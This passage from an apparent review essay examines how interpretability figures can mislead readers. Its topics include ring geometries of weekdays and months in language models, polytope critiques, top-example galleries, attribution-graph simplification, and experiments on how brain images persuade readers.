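The prompts also affect which components contain the ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The first component then mostly separated the clock times, and the ring appeared in the second and third, so a plot of only the first two would not have shown it.

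The calendar order is the most impressive part of the picture. Seven items can go round a ring in 360 orders, if rotations and mirror images count as the same, so a random order of the days would match the calendar one time in 360. For the months, the odds are about one in 20 million. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of features and several pairs of components, but that isn't enough to explain the order of the months by chance. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the order of the days without a plot. In every model they fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven averages in the full space follows the calendar.

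### Why similar neighbours make a circle

The order must come from somewhere, and it could come from the text. Suppose that how similar two days are depends only on the gap between them, with a similarity of 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for adjacent days, 0.25 for days two apart and 0.125 for days three apart. A table of these numbers looks the same from every day's point of view. For any such table, the principal components are waves that go up and down a whole number of times per week. The variance along a wave with *k* cycles is proportional to

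$$\lambda_k = 1 + 2\left[0.5\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7} + 0.25\cos\frac{4\pi k}{7} + 0.125\cos\frac{6\pi k}{7}\right]$$

Each wave comes in two versions, a sine and a cosine, with equal variance.

| Cycles per week | Principal components | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | 60.6% |
| 2 | Third and fourth | 22.7% |
| 3 | Fifth and sixth | 16.7% |

In a plot of the first two components, day number *j* sits at (cos 2π*j*/7, sin 2π*j*/7), so the seven days form a regular heptagon even though nobody put a circle into the table. These two components capture only 60.6% of the variance, and the faster waves that a flat plot leaves out would make the loop weave, much as Modell and colleagues saw in three dimensions.

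If all seven days were equally similar, every wave would have the same variance, and no plane would capture more variance than another. Chari and Pachter point out that PCA then amounts to a random projection, which can produce illusory patterns of its own. PCA guarantees the ring if similarities fade smoothly around the week, but whether they do depends on the data.

Sequences that don't repeat also form curves in these plots. For the three towns along a road in the earlier example, the first component was proportional to (1, 0, −1). The second is proportional to (1, −2, 1), which separates the middle town from the two end towns. Plotting one against the other makes the straight road look like an arch. Karkada and colleagues derived this open loop for historical years. Engels and colleagues had also described their years as circular, and drew them using the third and fourth components, but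 a circle would wrongly imply that 1999 comes just before 1900. We can learn little from the bend in such a plot about how the model treats time, though the order of the years along the curve is informative.

Karkada and colleagues also tested what makes the months form a circle. They removed every direct count of two months occurring together from the statistics of English Wikipedia, then built word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left out May, which is also a common verb.) Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order.

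*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument by proving that other symmetries in word statistics lead to other predictable shapes. Language models' representations of celestial objects, for example, form a sphere, which the paper traces to one such symmetry.

The ring is real, in that the model has learned vectors with this arrangement. But a ring should be expected in any model that captures which words occur together, whether or not the model uses it. For example, when Engels and colleagues asked GPT-2 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it got 8 of 49 right. Answering "Monday" every time would have got 7. On months it got 10 of 144, when always giving the same month would have got 12.

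### Whether models calculate with the ring

Larger models can do these sums. Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for the ring in these models and intervened on it. They trained a probe to map the activation at each day's name to that day's place on a circle. They then moved the point to another day's place and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a question about the other day.

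That is good evidence that the plane holds the day in a form the model uses. It is weaker evidence that the day has to lie on a circle, partly because the probe had five dimensions in which to fit only seven days. The averages for seven days can differ in at most six dimensions. If all five of the probe's dimensions separate the days, it can explain five-sixths of the variance of a ring on average, even if the days are in an arbitrary order. Testing on new prompts wouldn't reveal this because they would contain the same seven days. For twelve months the fraction falls to five-elevenths, so a good fit is more informative. The PCA plots avoid the problem because PCA doesn't use the calendar.

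Engels and colleagues also moved the point across the plane, including well inside and outside the ring, and recorded Mistral's answer at each position. The answers formed wedges, so the angle mattered more than the distance from the centre. They took this as evidence that the model stores the day as an angle. But a model with seven separate detectors, each tuned to the direction of one day, would produce the same wedges if it always answered with the day whose detector responded most strongly.

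*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for ordinary numbers, and then converting 14 to February. A reader looking at the picture would naturally guess that the model starts at August on the ring of months and moves six places around it to February.

They found the sum by swapping parts of activations between prompts. When they moved the relevant part from "6+8=" at layer 18 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from the question about August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The swaps also gave different numbers for 3 and 15, which a model working on the ring of months couldn't have told apart because both mean March. For questions the model got wrong, such as twenty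 months after October, the swap still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had evidently added correctly and then failed to convert sums such as 30 into months.

A ring of months or days appears at the start, on the word in the question, and again from about layers 22 to 25, where the model prepares its answer. Feucht and colleagues couldn't find it reliably at layer 18, where the addition happens. They found other circles there with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Just 28 neurons in that layer do most of the adding, and switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

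This is compatible with the intervention by Engels and colleagues. Moving "August" to another place on the ring changes which month the model reads, which changes the answer however the model then does the addition. Their experiment established that the ring is an input to the calculation. Feucht and colleagues tested only one model and only forward steps, so other models might still add by rotation.

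### The space between Monday and Tuesday

A smooth curve through seven dots, one for each day of the week, suggests that points between the dots also have meanings, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" falls slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues steered smoothly along the curve, which also supports this reading.

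Gupta and colleagues repeated both tests on Llama 3.1 8B and came to a different view. Clock times shifted the days around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

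The smooth steering also depended on the layer. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output stayed nearly constant around each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gap between those days either. Their activations mostly stayed on the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved inwards as the doubt grew.

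They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. This is not settled, since they admit they are unsure how reliably low sensitivity identifies the states a model really uses, and part of the step-like pattern comes from the names of the days in the output. Still, nobody has yet found ordinary text whose representation falls in the gaps between the dots.

Gupta and colleagues also plotted individual activations as well as the averages. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages that ended in a weekday, the activations for a single day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifts all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clear clusters appeared. The ring of averages therefore shows a real arrangement,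 but only within a given context. In raw activations from ordinary text, the days overlap a good deal.

### Polytopes from nonsense categories

The dispute over polytopes concerns *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025). Park and colleagues studied unembedding vectors. Each token has one, and a model compares it with its final activation to compute how likely that token is to come next. From the vectors for words such as "dog" and "tiger", they estimated a vector for "mammal", and they did the same for "bird", "fish" and other categories. They argued that a set of categories forms a polytope with one category at each corner, and that a hierarchy shows up as right angles, so that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". They checked this on the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3,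 using more than 900 concepts from the lexical database WordNet.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, ran the same code on inputs that should have produced different pictures. They made up five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated objects each. These categories formed polytopes and showed the same right angles, as did the animal categories when the researchers replaced the model's unembedding vectors with random ones. Their post criticizes the paper by Park and colleagues by name, and their conference poster describes that paper as an oral paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, that had also won a workshop prize.

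The plots of random vectors serve as a null figure for the original plots, and two facts about high dimensions explain why they match. The first is that random directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in *n* dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. Park and colleagues tested a version of Gemma in which *n* is 2,048, so a typical cosine is about 0.022 and a typical angle is within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. They also whitened the vectors first, stretching and squeezing the space until the whole vocabulary varied equally in every direction, which pushes the vectors even closer to perpendicular.

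Once the words are perpendicular, any hierarchy over them produces the right angles. Let *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* be six perpendicular vectors of length 1, and put the first three in a made-up category called "blegg", as Golechha and colleagues do. If the vector for the category is the average of its members, then

$$\text{blegg} \cdot (a - \text{blegg}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

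The category is perpendicular to the step from the category to its member, just like "animal" and the step to "mammal", although the grouping is arbitrary. (Golechha and colleagues add the vectors where this example averages them. With sums, this particular product is −2, so their own version of the example fails, but the argument holds.)

Polytopes are also hard to avoid. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. A handful of category vectors in 2,048 dimensions would almost never line up that way. It is also unsurprising that other concepts fall outside the triangle, since a point would have to lie exactly in the triangle's plane to be inside it. In a two-dimensional plot, though, a point far from that plane can appear to be inside the triangle.

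Golechha and colleagues also plotted joy against sadness and got right angles, which they considered absurd because opposites should point in opposite directions. This is their weakest test, because words for opposite emotions occur in much the same sentences, so there is no strong reason to expect a language model to give them opposite vectors. The tests with nonsense categories and random vectors are stronger evidence because they don't rely on any intuition about what the angles should be.

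So the method itself produces the polytope's corners and edges, as well as angles close to 90 degrees. A more demanding test would estimate a category's vector from some of its words and check whether the remaining words land near the same corner. The remaining words for mammals should, because mammals have something in common, but those from a nonsense category should not. For the right angles, Golechha and colleagues suggest a baseline in which the cosines would have to be clearly smaller than the roughly 0.022 expected by chance.

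The criticism doesn't show that models lack a geometry for hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes such a geometry to the statistics of text, as Karkada and colleagues did for circles, and random vectors don't reflect those statistics. But the original interpretation has spread beyond the people who study the geometry. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) cites the polytopes and right angles as recent findings and as a reason to expect that safety-relevant concepts also have a rich geometry.

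## Galleries of top examples and simplified circuit diagrams

A neuron may respond to thousands of texts, and a language model may use thousands of features to produce one word. Authors have to leave most of these out of a figure, and their selection can mislead readers even when everything shown is accurate.

### How researchers make a gallery

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run many texts through the network and print the few that produce the strongest responses. They then look for a pattern in these texts and name the neuron after it. They do the same for sparse autoencoder features, and for image models they print photographs or cropped patches.

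Suppose a feature responds to 10,000 texts in a collection, and the ten strongest responses are all to texts about lighthouses. Further down the ranking, lighthouses become rarer:

| Rank | Number of texts | Typical response | Share about lighthouses | Texts about lighthouses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 11–100 | 90 | 8 | 80% | 72 |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 4 | 30% | 270 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 5% | 450 |
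| All | 10,000 | | 8% | 802 |

The label "lighthouses" fits all ten texts in a gallery of the feature's top examples, but only 8% of all the texts that the feature responds to. Weighting each text by the strength of the response, because weak responses may affect the network less, raises that share to only 16%.

The label has some basis, because if one text in a thousand in the collection is about lighthouses, 8% is 80 times the usual rate. But a reader of the gallery would expect the feature to respond to lighthouses and little else. The gallery also can't show how many lighthouse texts get no response, because those texts never enter the ranking.

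One remedy is to print weaker examples too. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this for features of Anthropic's language models by adding texts with responses spread between the maximum and zero. This helps, but it can still overrepresent strong responses. In the lighthouse example, 9,000 of the texts have a response of about 1, but a sample spaced evenly from 10 down to 0 would include only one or two of them.

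### One neuron, three meanings

The choice of texts can matter as much as the cut-off. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

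Any one of these galleries would have made a convincing figure. To find out how common the problem was, Bolukbasi and colleagues prepared sets of ten sentences from four collections. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 neurons in random proportions), and some only randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or random picks.

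| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The random directions serve as a control for the neurons. There is no reason to think BERT uses these directions, but their galleries looked just as meaningful as the neurons' did. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

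Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the patterns mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so if a question about a song lies farthest along some direction, other questions about songs will lie close behind it. The top ten will then share a theme whichever direction the researchers pick. The four collections also occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction differ from one collection to another. The annotators also contributed to the patterns, with individual averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

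The neurons do carry some consistent information. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's response and counted the words in each band. Within any single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, this happened in all four datasets. Some directions therefore seem to have a meaning that holds across datasets, but a gallery of ten sentences is a poor way to find it.

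Later researchers have tried to avoid the problem by drawing examples from more than one source. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings may escape the illusion because each neuron it studies promotes one particular next word, and because each neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of a varied dataset. The paper concedes that a neuron could still be misleading if its strongest responses occurred in only one kind of text.

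### Galleries from networks with random weights

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find features with one meaning each, unlike neurons that mix several. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look meaningful must come from something the network learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Earlier researchers had randomised networks in a similar way to test saliency maps.

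Another language model read the top examples for 100 features from each autoencoder and wrote a label for each feature. It then used the label to judge whether the feature responded to marked words in new excerpts. Labels for the random networks did about as well as labels for the trained ones, and both did far better than labels for a control in which each word received new random numbers every time it occurred.

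A network with random weights still computes much the same numbers each time it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. In an appendix, Heap and colleagues print three features from each of three random versions of the largest model, and each of the nine responds to a single token. One responds to "Stark", and its top examples mention Starkville in Mississippi, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and the film character Tony Stark, but its automatic label describes people or entities with authority over something. Another responds to "papers", and its label is mostly about written documents, although the top example is about abrasive papers. Readers can tell from the highlighted words in these galleries that each feature responds to a single token, but they would miss this if they read only the labels.

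Heap and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that does separate trained from random networks. They calculated what share *p* of a feature's total response went to each token in its top examples, and then the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{t} p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and still matched their labels well.

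Other researchers who replied mostly accepted the data. A forum post titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays their view that the results are valid but partly due to the automatic labelling, and points out that the sampled random features are single-token ones. Heap and colleagues now draw a similar conclusion. Their paper was earlier titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", which readers could easily take as a verdict on the whole method. The current title attributes the problem to the metrics, and they write that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models than from random ones.

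In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Labels for these features were right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a normal autoencoder of the same type.

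Their labelling test used 50 excerpts that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 that didn't. If the activating excerpts were a random sample of everything that activates the feature, the lighthouse label would get about 4 of them right and all 50 of the others, scoring only 54%. So 88% is good evidence that the labels hold well beyond the top ten examples, but much weaker evidence that the network itself uses those directions.

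The restricted features were less random than they may sound, because a direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. That leaves the autoencoder a lot of room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, performance dropped more. The share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of autoencoder, and the score on a test of targeted edits to the model's answers fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 for another.

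Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested found only 7% to 9% of these features while explaining about 71% of the variance, and the fourth found 43%. The features found were mainly the most frequent ones. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on the method. That seems right, but the results still mean that a gallery with a plausible label is very little evidence for a feature unless researchers also show what the same pipeline produces from a random source.

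### Images made for a neuron

Researchers who study image models can also generate a picture for a neuron instead of choosing one. The usual method adjusts an image step by step until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) point out in *VITAL* that the results are often full of repetitive patterns that people can't recognise. Their own method adjusts the image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real reference images. For a neuron that stands for a class, such as candles, the references are random training images of that class. For other neurons, the references are the image patches that produce the strongest responses.

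The new images look much more natural, and Görgün and colleagues report that the images did better in a study with human participants. But some of that naturalness comes from the reference images. They object to rival methods that rely on image generators because viewers can't tell which parts of an image come from the network under study, and a milder form of this objection applies to their own method. For neurons inside the network, the reference images are a gallery of top examples, so any bias in that selection carries over to the new image. A caption can also shape what viewers see, since people who know that an image represents the class "candle" will probably find a candle in it. They are therefore poor judges of whether the image alone conveys one.

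### From millions of arrows to a few boxes

Researchers also use galleries to name the features in circuit diagrams, where boxes represent features and arrows show how one feature influences another. Ameisen and colleagues draw such diagrams, called attribution graphs, for single prompts. In their main example, an 18-layer language model receives "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The simplified diagram has boxes for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and arrows lead from them through boxes such as "say DA_" to the answer.

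The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to do the job of some of the model's components, using features like those of a sparse autoencoder. With this substitute in place, the model gave the same next word as the original on only 50% of test prompts, all of which the original had predicted correctly but without high confidence. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections that make the output match exactly. The graph shows these as error nodes, which stand for whatever the features failed to capture.

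The graphs also hold the model's attention patterns fixed. These patterns determine how much information each word receives from earlier ones, so a graph can show what information moved between words, but not why it moved. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention patterns.

Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of arrows. The researchers use software to remove the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. They then choose the features they consider important, combine similar ones into groups called supernodes, and name the groups by hand. They tried to automate the grouping but found that no method could handle all the cases.

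*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores that measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or the prompt rather than error nodes, weighted toward nodes with more influence on the output. Replacement is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through features.

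The replacement score is stricter than completeness because a single gap anywhere in a path means the path isn't fully explained. If 80% of the input to every node is explained, only 64% of two-step paths and 51% of three-step paths are fully explained. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. Paths tend to be longer in graphs built from per-layer transcoders, so there are more places for a gap.

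Pruning lowers the scores further, since anything removed from the graph counts as unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for an acronym prompt at four settings:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The cleanest of these graphs has about a ninth as many nodes as the fullest one and leaves more than three times as much unexplained. The simplified diagrams that most readers look at contain even less, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much the diagrams explain. They say the diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that detect a maths problem. Omitting these parts is reasonable in a diagram meant to highlight one mechanism, but readers may well take the diagram for the whole mechanism.

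### How papers show the unexplained part

Some papers report scores for a graph that readers never see. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reports completeness and replacement scores for unpruned graphs from 300 conversations. These scores are useful for comparing methods, but a pruned drawing would score lower. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes scores that better match its diagrams, which usually have 30 to 50 named supernodes. It defines both scores to count only features in these supernodes.

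The way authors draw errors also affects how much of the computation looks unexplained. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1, merges the error nodes for different positions in an image or prompt into one node per layer and data stream. This makes the graph much smaller, but readers who judge the unexplained part by counting error nodes will underestimate it. The size of an arrow or node would be a better guide if authors drew it in proportion to its influence.

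Even a score of 1 on both measures wouldn't make the diagram a full explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate a model's output from an attribution graph alone. An arrow from "Digital" to "say DA_" shows how much the first contributed to the second on this prompt. Readers can't work out from it what would happen if "Digital" were twice as strong, because the graph leaves out the function that connects the two. The paper calls its own explanations incomplete for this reason.

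### How much the diagram could change

A single diagram also hides how much the result depends on the researchers' settings. Ameisen and colleagues drew graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with both layer-by-layer and cross-layer transcoders. The layer-by-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph collapsed them into features in the first layer. The layer-by-layer graph also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the other graph did not show. The researchers acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the simpler diagram is wrong about the mechanism.

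Autoencoders trained on the same activations can also learn substantially different features if training starts from different random numbers, according to earlier findings cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). The paper itself finds that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Features that don't reappear have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface details of the text, though as a group they cover much the same directions in each run.

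This evidence concerns single features in autoencoders, and circuits built from transcoders may behave differently. If it also applies to circuits, the most influential boxes in a diagram are probably more reliable than the minor ones. Authors could test this by training a second transcoder and redrawing the diagram for the same prompt. Showing both diagrams would let readers see how much the circuit varies between training runs.

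Each graph also describes only one prompt, but readers can easily take a diagram for 36 + 59 as showing how the model adds in general. Ameisen and colleagues did more than most to support that reading by examining features across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found connections similar to those in the single graph.

Authors usually also choose which prompts to publish, and may soon have automated help. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model scores graphs from 1 to 10 on five kinds of interestingness, including how unexpected the mechanism is. These scores could save a lot of time, but if researchers publish the highest-scoring graphs, readers will overestimate how often models do something surprising.

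### The case for simple diagrams

A diagram with a million arrows would teach readers little, so the realistic alternative to a simplified diagram is often no diagram. Ameisen and colleagues also treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. For 36 + 59, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. Only the last digit changed, as they had expected from the diagram. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

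Broader tests of the graphs found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. Changing an activation in both the real model and its substitute had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows.

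Interactive versions are the other main defence. Ameisen and colleagues publish graphs in which readers can click on a node, see its gallery and trace its connections. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes tools that let anyone make graphs for openly available models and explore them on the website Neuronpedia. Anthropic says in the same piece that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

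Interactive galleries let readers check how features are grouped in a simplified diagram. In a diagram of how the model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues disclose this and include the feature because it matters for this prompt. A reader of the interactive version can open the gallery and decide whether the grouping is fair, but has to check each feature separately. In a screenshot of the simplified diagram, the feature appears only as part of a box labeled with Michael Jordan's name.

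## Experiments on how images, annotations and animation sway readers

The borders authors add to maps, the colours they give clusters and the names they give circuit boxes may or may not change what readers believe. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to see different drawings of the same result, then compare what the groups conclude. Psychologists have done this many times with brain scans, which, like interpretability figures, are colourful pictures of a system's insides made from indirect measurements. The usual scanning method, fMRI, tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

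### Brain images beside an article

McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 undergraduates three short articles that made deliberately poor arguments from invented brain-imaging studies. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated from 1 to 4 whether the scientific reasoning made sense. The articles with brain images got the highest ratings, although the images only repeated information in the text.

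In a second experiment, McCabe and Castel compared the brain image with an equally colourful map of brain activity that people were less likely to recognise as a brain. The brain image did better again, but the difference (t = 1.85 with 128 people) is statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. The third experiment used a real BBC article about using brain scans as lie detectors. Among 108 students, those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion. The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations.

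McCabe and Castel described their effect as "not large", but other writers soon made it sound much bigger. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, quote a medical journal that called brain images potentially "extremely misleading". The researchers had wanted to build on the lie-detector experiment but had trouble reproducing it, so they repeated it ten times with 1,971 people. Only one of the ten results was statistically significant, and four pointed slightly the other way. When they combined all ten with the original data, a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

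The answers in these replications had a standard deviation of about 0.62 points, so 0.07 points is roughly 0.11 standard deviations. A single experiment would need about 2,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. With 108 people, a difference has to reach about 0.38 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.11, any significant result from an experiment of that size overstates it more than threefold, and the original 0.40 may well be overstated for this reason.

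The evidence is also compatible with no effect, and the top of the interval is only about 0.23 standard deviations.

### When readers can compare

The effect seems to depend on whether people see more than one kind of picture. Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no bias in four experiments that repeated or adapted the earlier ones. In a fifth, people could compare a brain image directly with other ways of showing the data, and a bias appeared. The brain image raised ratings by about half a standard deviation when it came after a version without one, but made no difference when it came first (−0.02 standard deviations).

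People are somewhat more likely to believe that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches if they see a photograph of macadamia nuts beside the claim, though the photograph is no evidence either way. Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020) cite an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. The effect appears only when the same person judges some claims with photographs and others without, and only when the photograph is related to the claim. The usual explanation is that a related picture makes a claim easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

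In four experiments, Nadarevic and colleagues found that repetition and a credible source both made claims seem truer, but they found no effect of pictures. They had planned for as few as 60 people per experiment, which they calculated was enough to detect moderate effects, so they could easily have missed an effect size of 0.23.

Most readers of an interpretability paper see one version of its main figure, so the experiments with separate groups are the better guide to their reactions. But readers sometimes compare papers. A reviewer may score a paper with a table of R² values just after one with a glowing map, and on social media an animated map appears alongside text-only posts. The fifth experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues suggests that the more impressive picture could have an advantage in such cases. Readers also compare a null figure with the real one beside it, but both panels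 have the same design, so the contrast comes from the data.

### Specific conclusions

Ratings of a whole article may miss changes in what people infer from it. In *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias*, Baker, Schweitzer and colleagues (2013) had 73 students read about a man on trial for assaulting his neighbour. A neurologist said that damage to the man's frontal lobe may have weakened his self-control. Some students saw a scan of his brain beside a normal one, and others saw a bar graph of brain activity.

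The type of picture had no significant effect on the verdict or on how severely the students wanted to punish the defendant. But students who saw the scan thought he was more likely to offend again than those who saw the graph did (an average of 6.24 out of 7, compared with 5.44; p = 0.005). This was one of three outcomes in a small experiment. The scan also showed a large dark area that was absent from the normal brain, while the graph showed only lower activity, so students who saw the scan had some reason to think the damage was permanent.

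Baker and colleagues also tracked the students' eye movements. After adjusting for area, they found that students spent a little over half as long on the scan's caption as on the graph's. This may be because a bar graph is hard to understand without its caption. If readers also skim the captions of maps and heat maps, many will miss a caveat that appears only there.

### Irrelevant neuroscience in words

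Adding neuroscience to the text has a clearer effect than adding a picture. Michael and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which people rated bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without irrelevant remarks about the brain. Across the original experiment and five replications, the remarks raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (interval 0.23 to 0.57). That is about 0.4 standard deviations, between three and four times the effect of the brain image.

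*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, December 2024) shows how much this depends on the reader. Its material included the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while a bad one only restated the finding. Some versions of each began with an extra sentence that explained nothing, saying that brain scans link the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe.

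Online, 430 people rated up to four explanations each. The coefficients of the statistical model that Väth and colleagues fitted imply these effects of the extra sentence:

| Expertise of the reader | People | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
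| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

Replacing a bad explanation with a good one also multiplied the odds by 2.0. Adding a meaningless sentence about brain scans had the same effect on readers with only a high school diploma, but neuroscientists rated explanations lower when they included one. In the model, each step in expertise changes the effect by the same amount, so the table is smoother than the raw ratings.

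Ratings also varied about as much between the 18 topics as between good and bad explanations. Väth and colleagues had also tested one topic, the curse of knowledge, with 887 students in their own lectures. The extra sentence lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2. An experiment with a single text or figure can therefore give a misleading answer about texts or figures in general.

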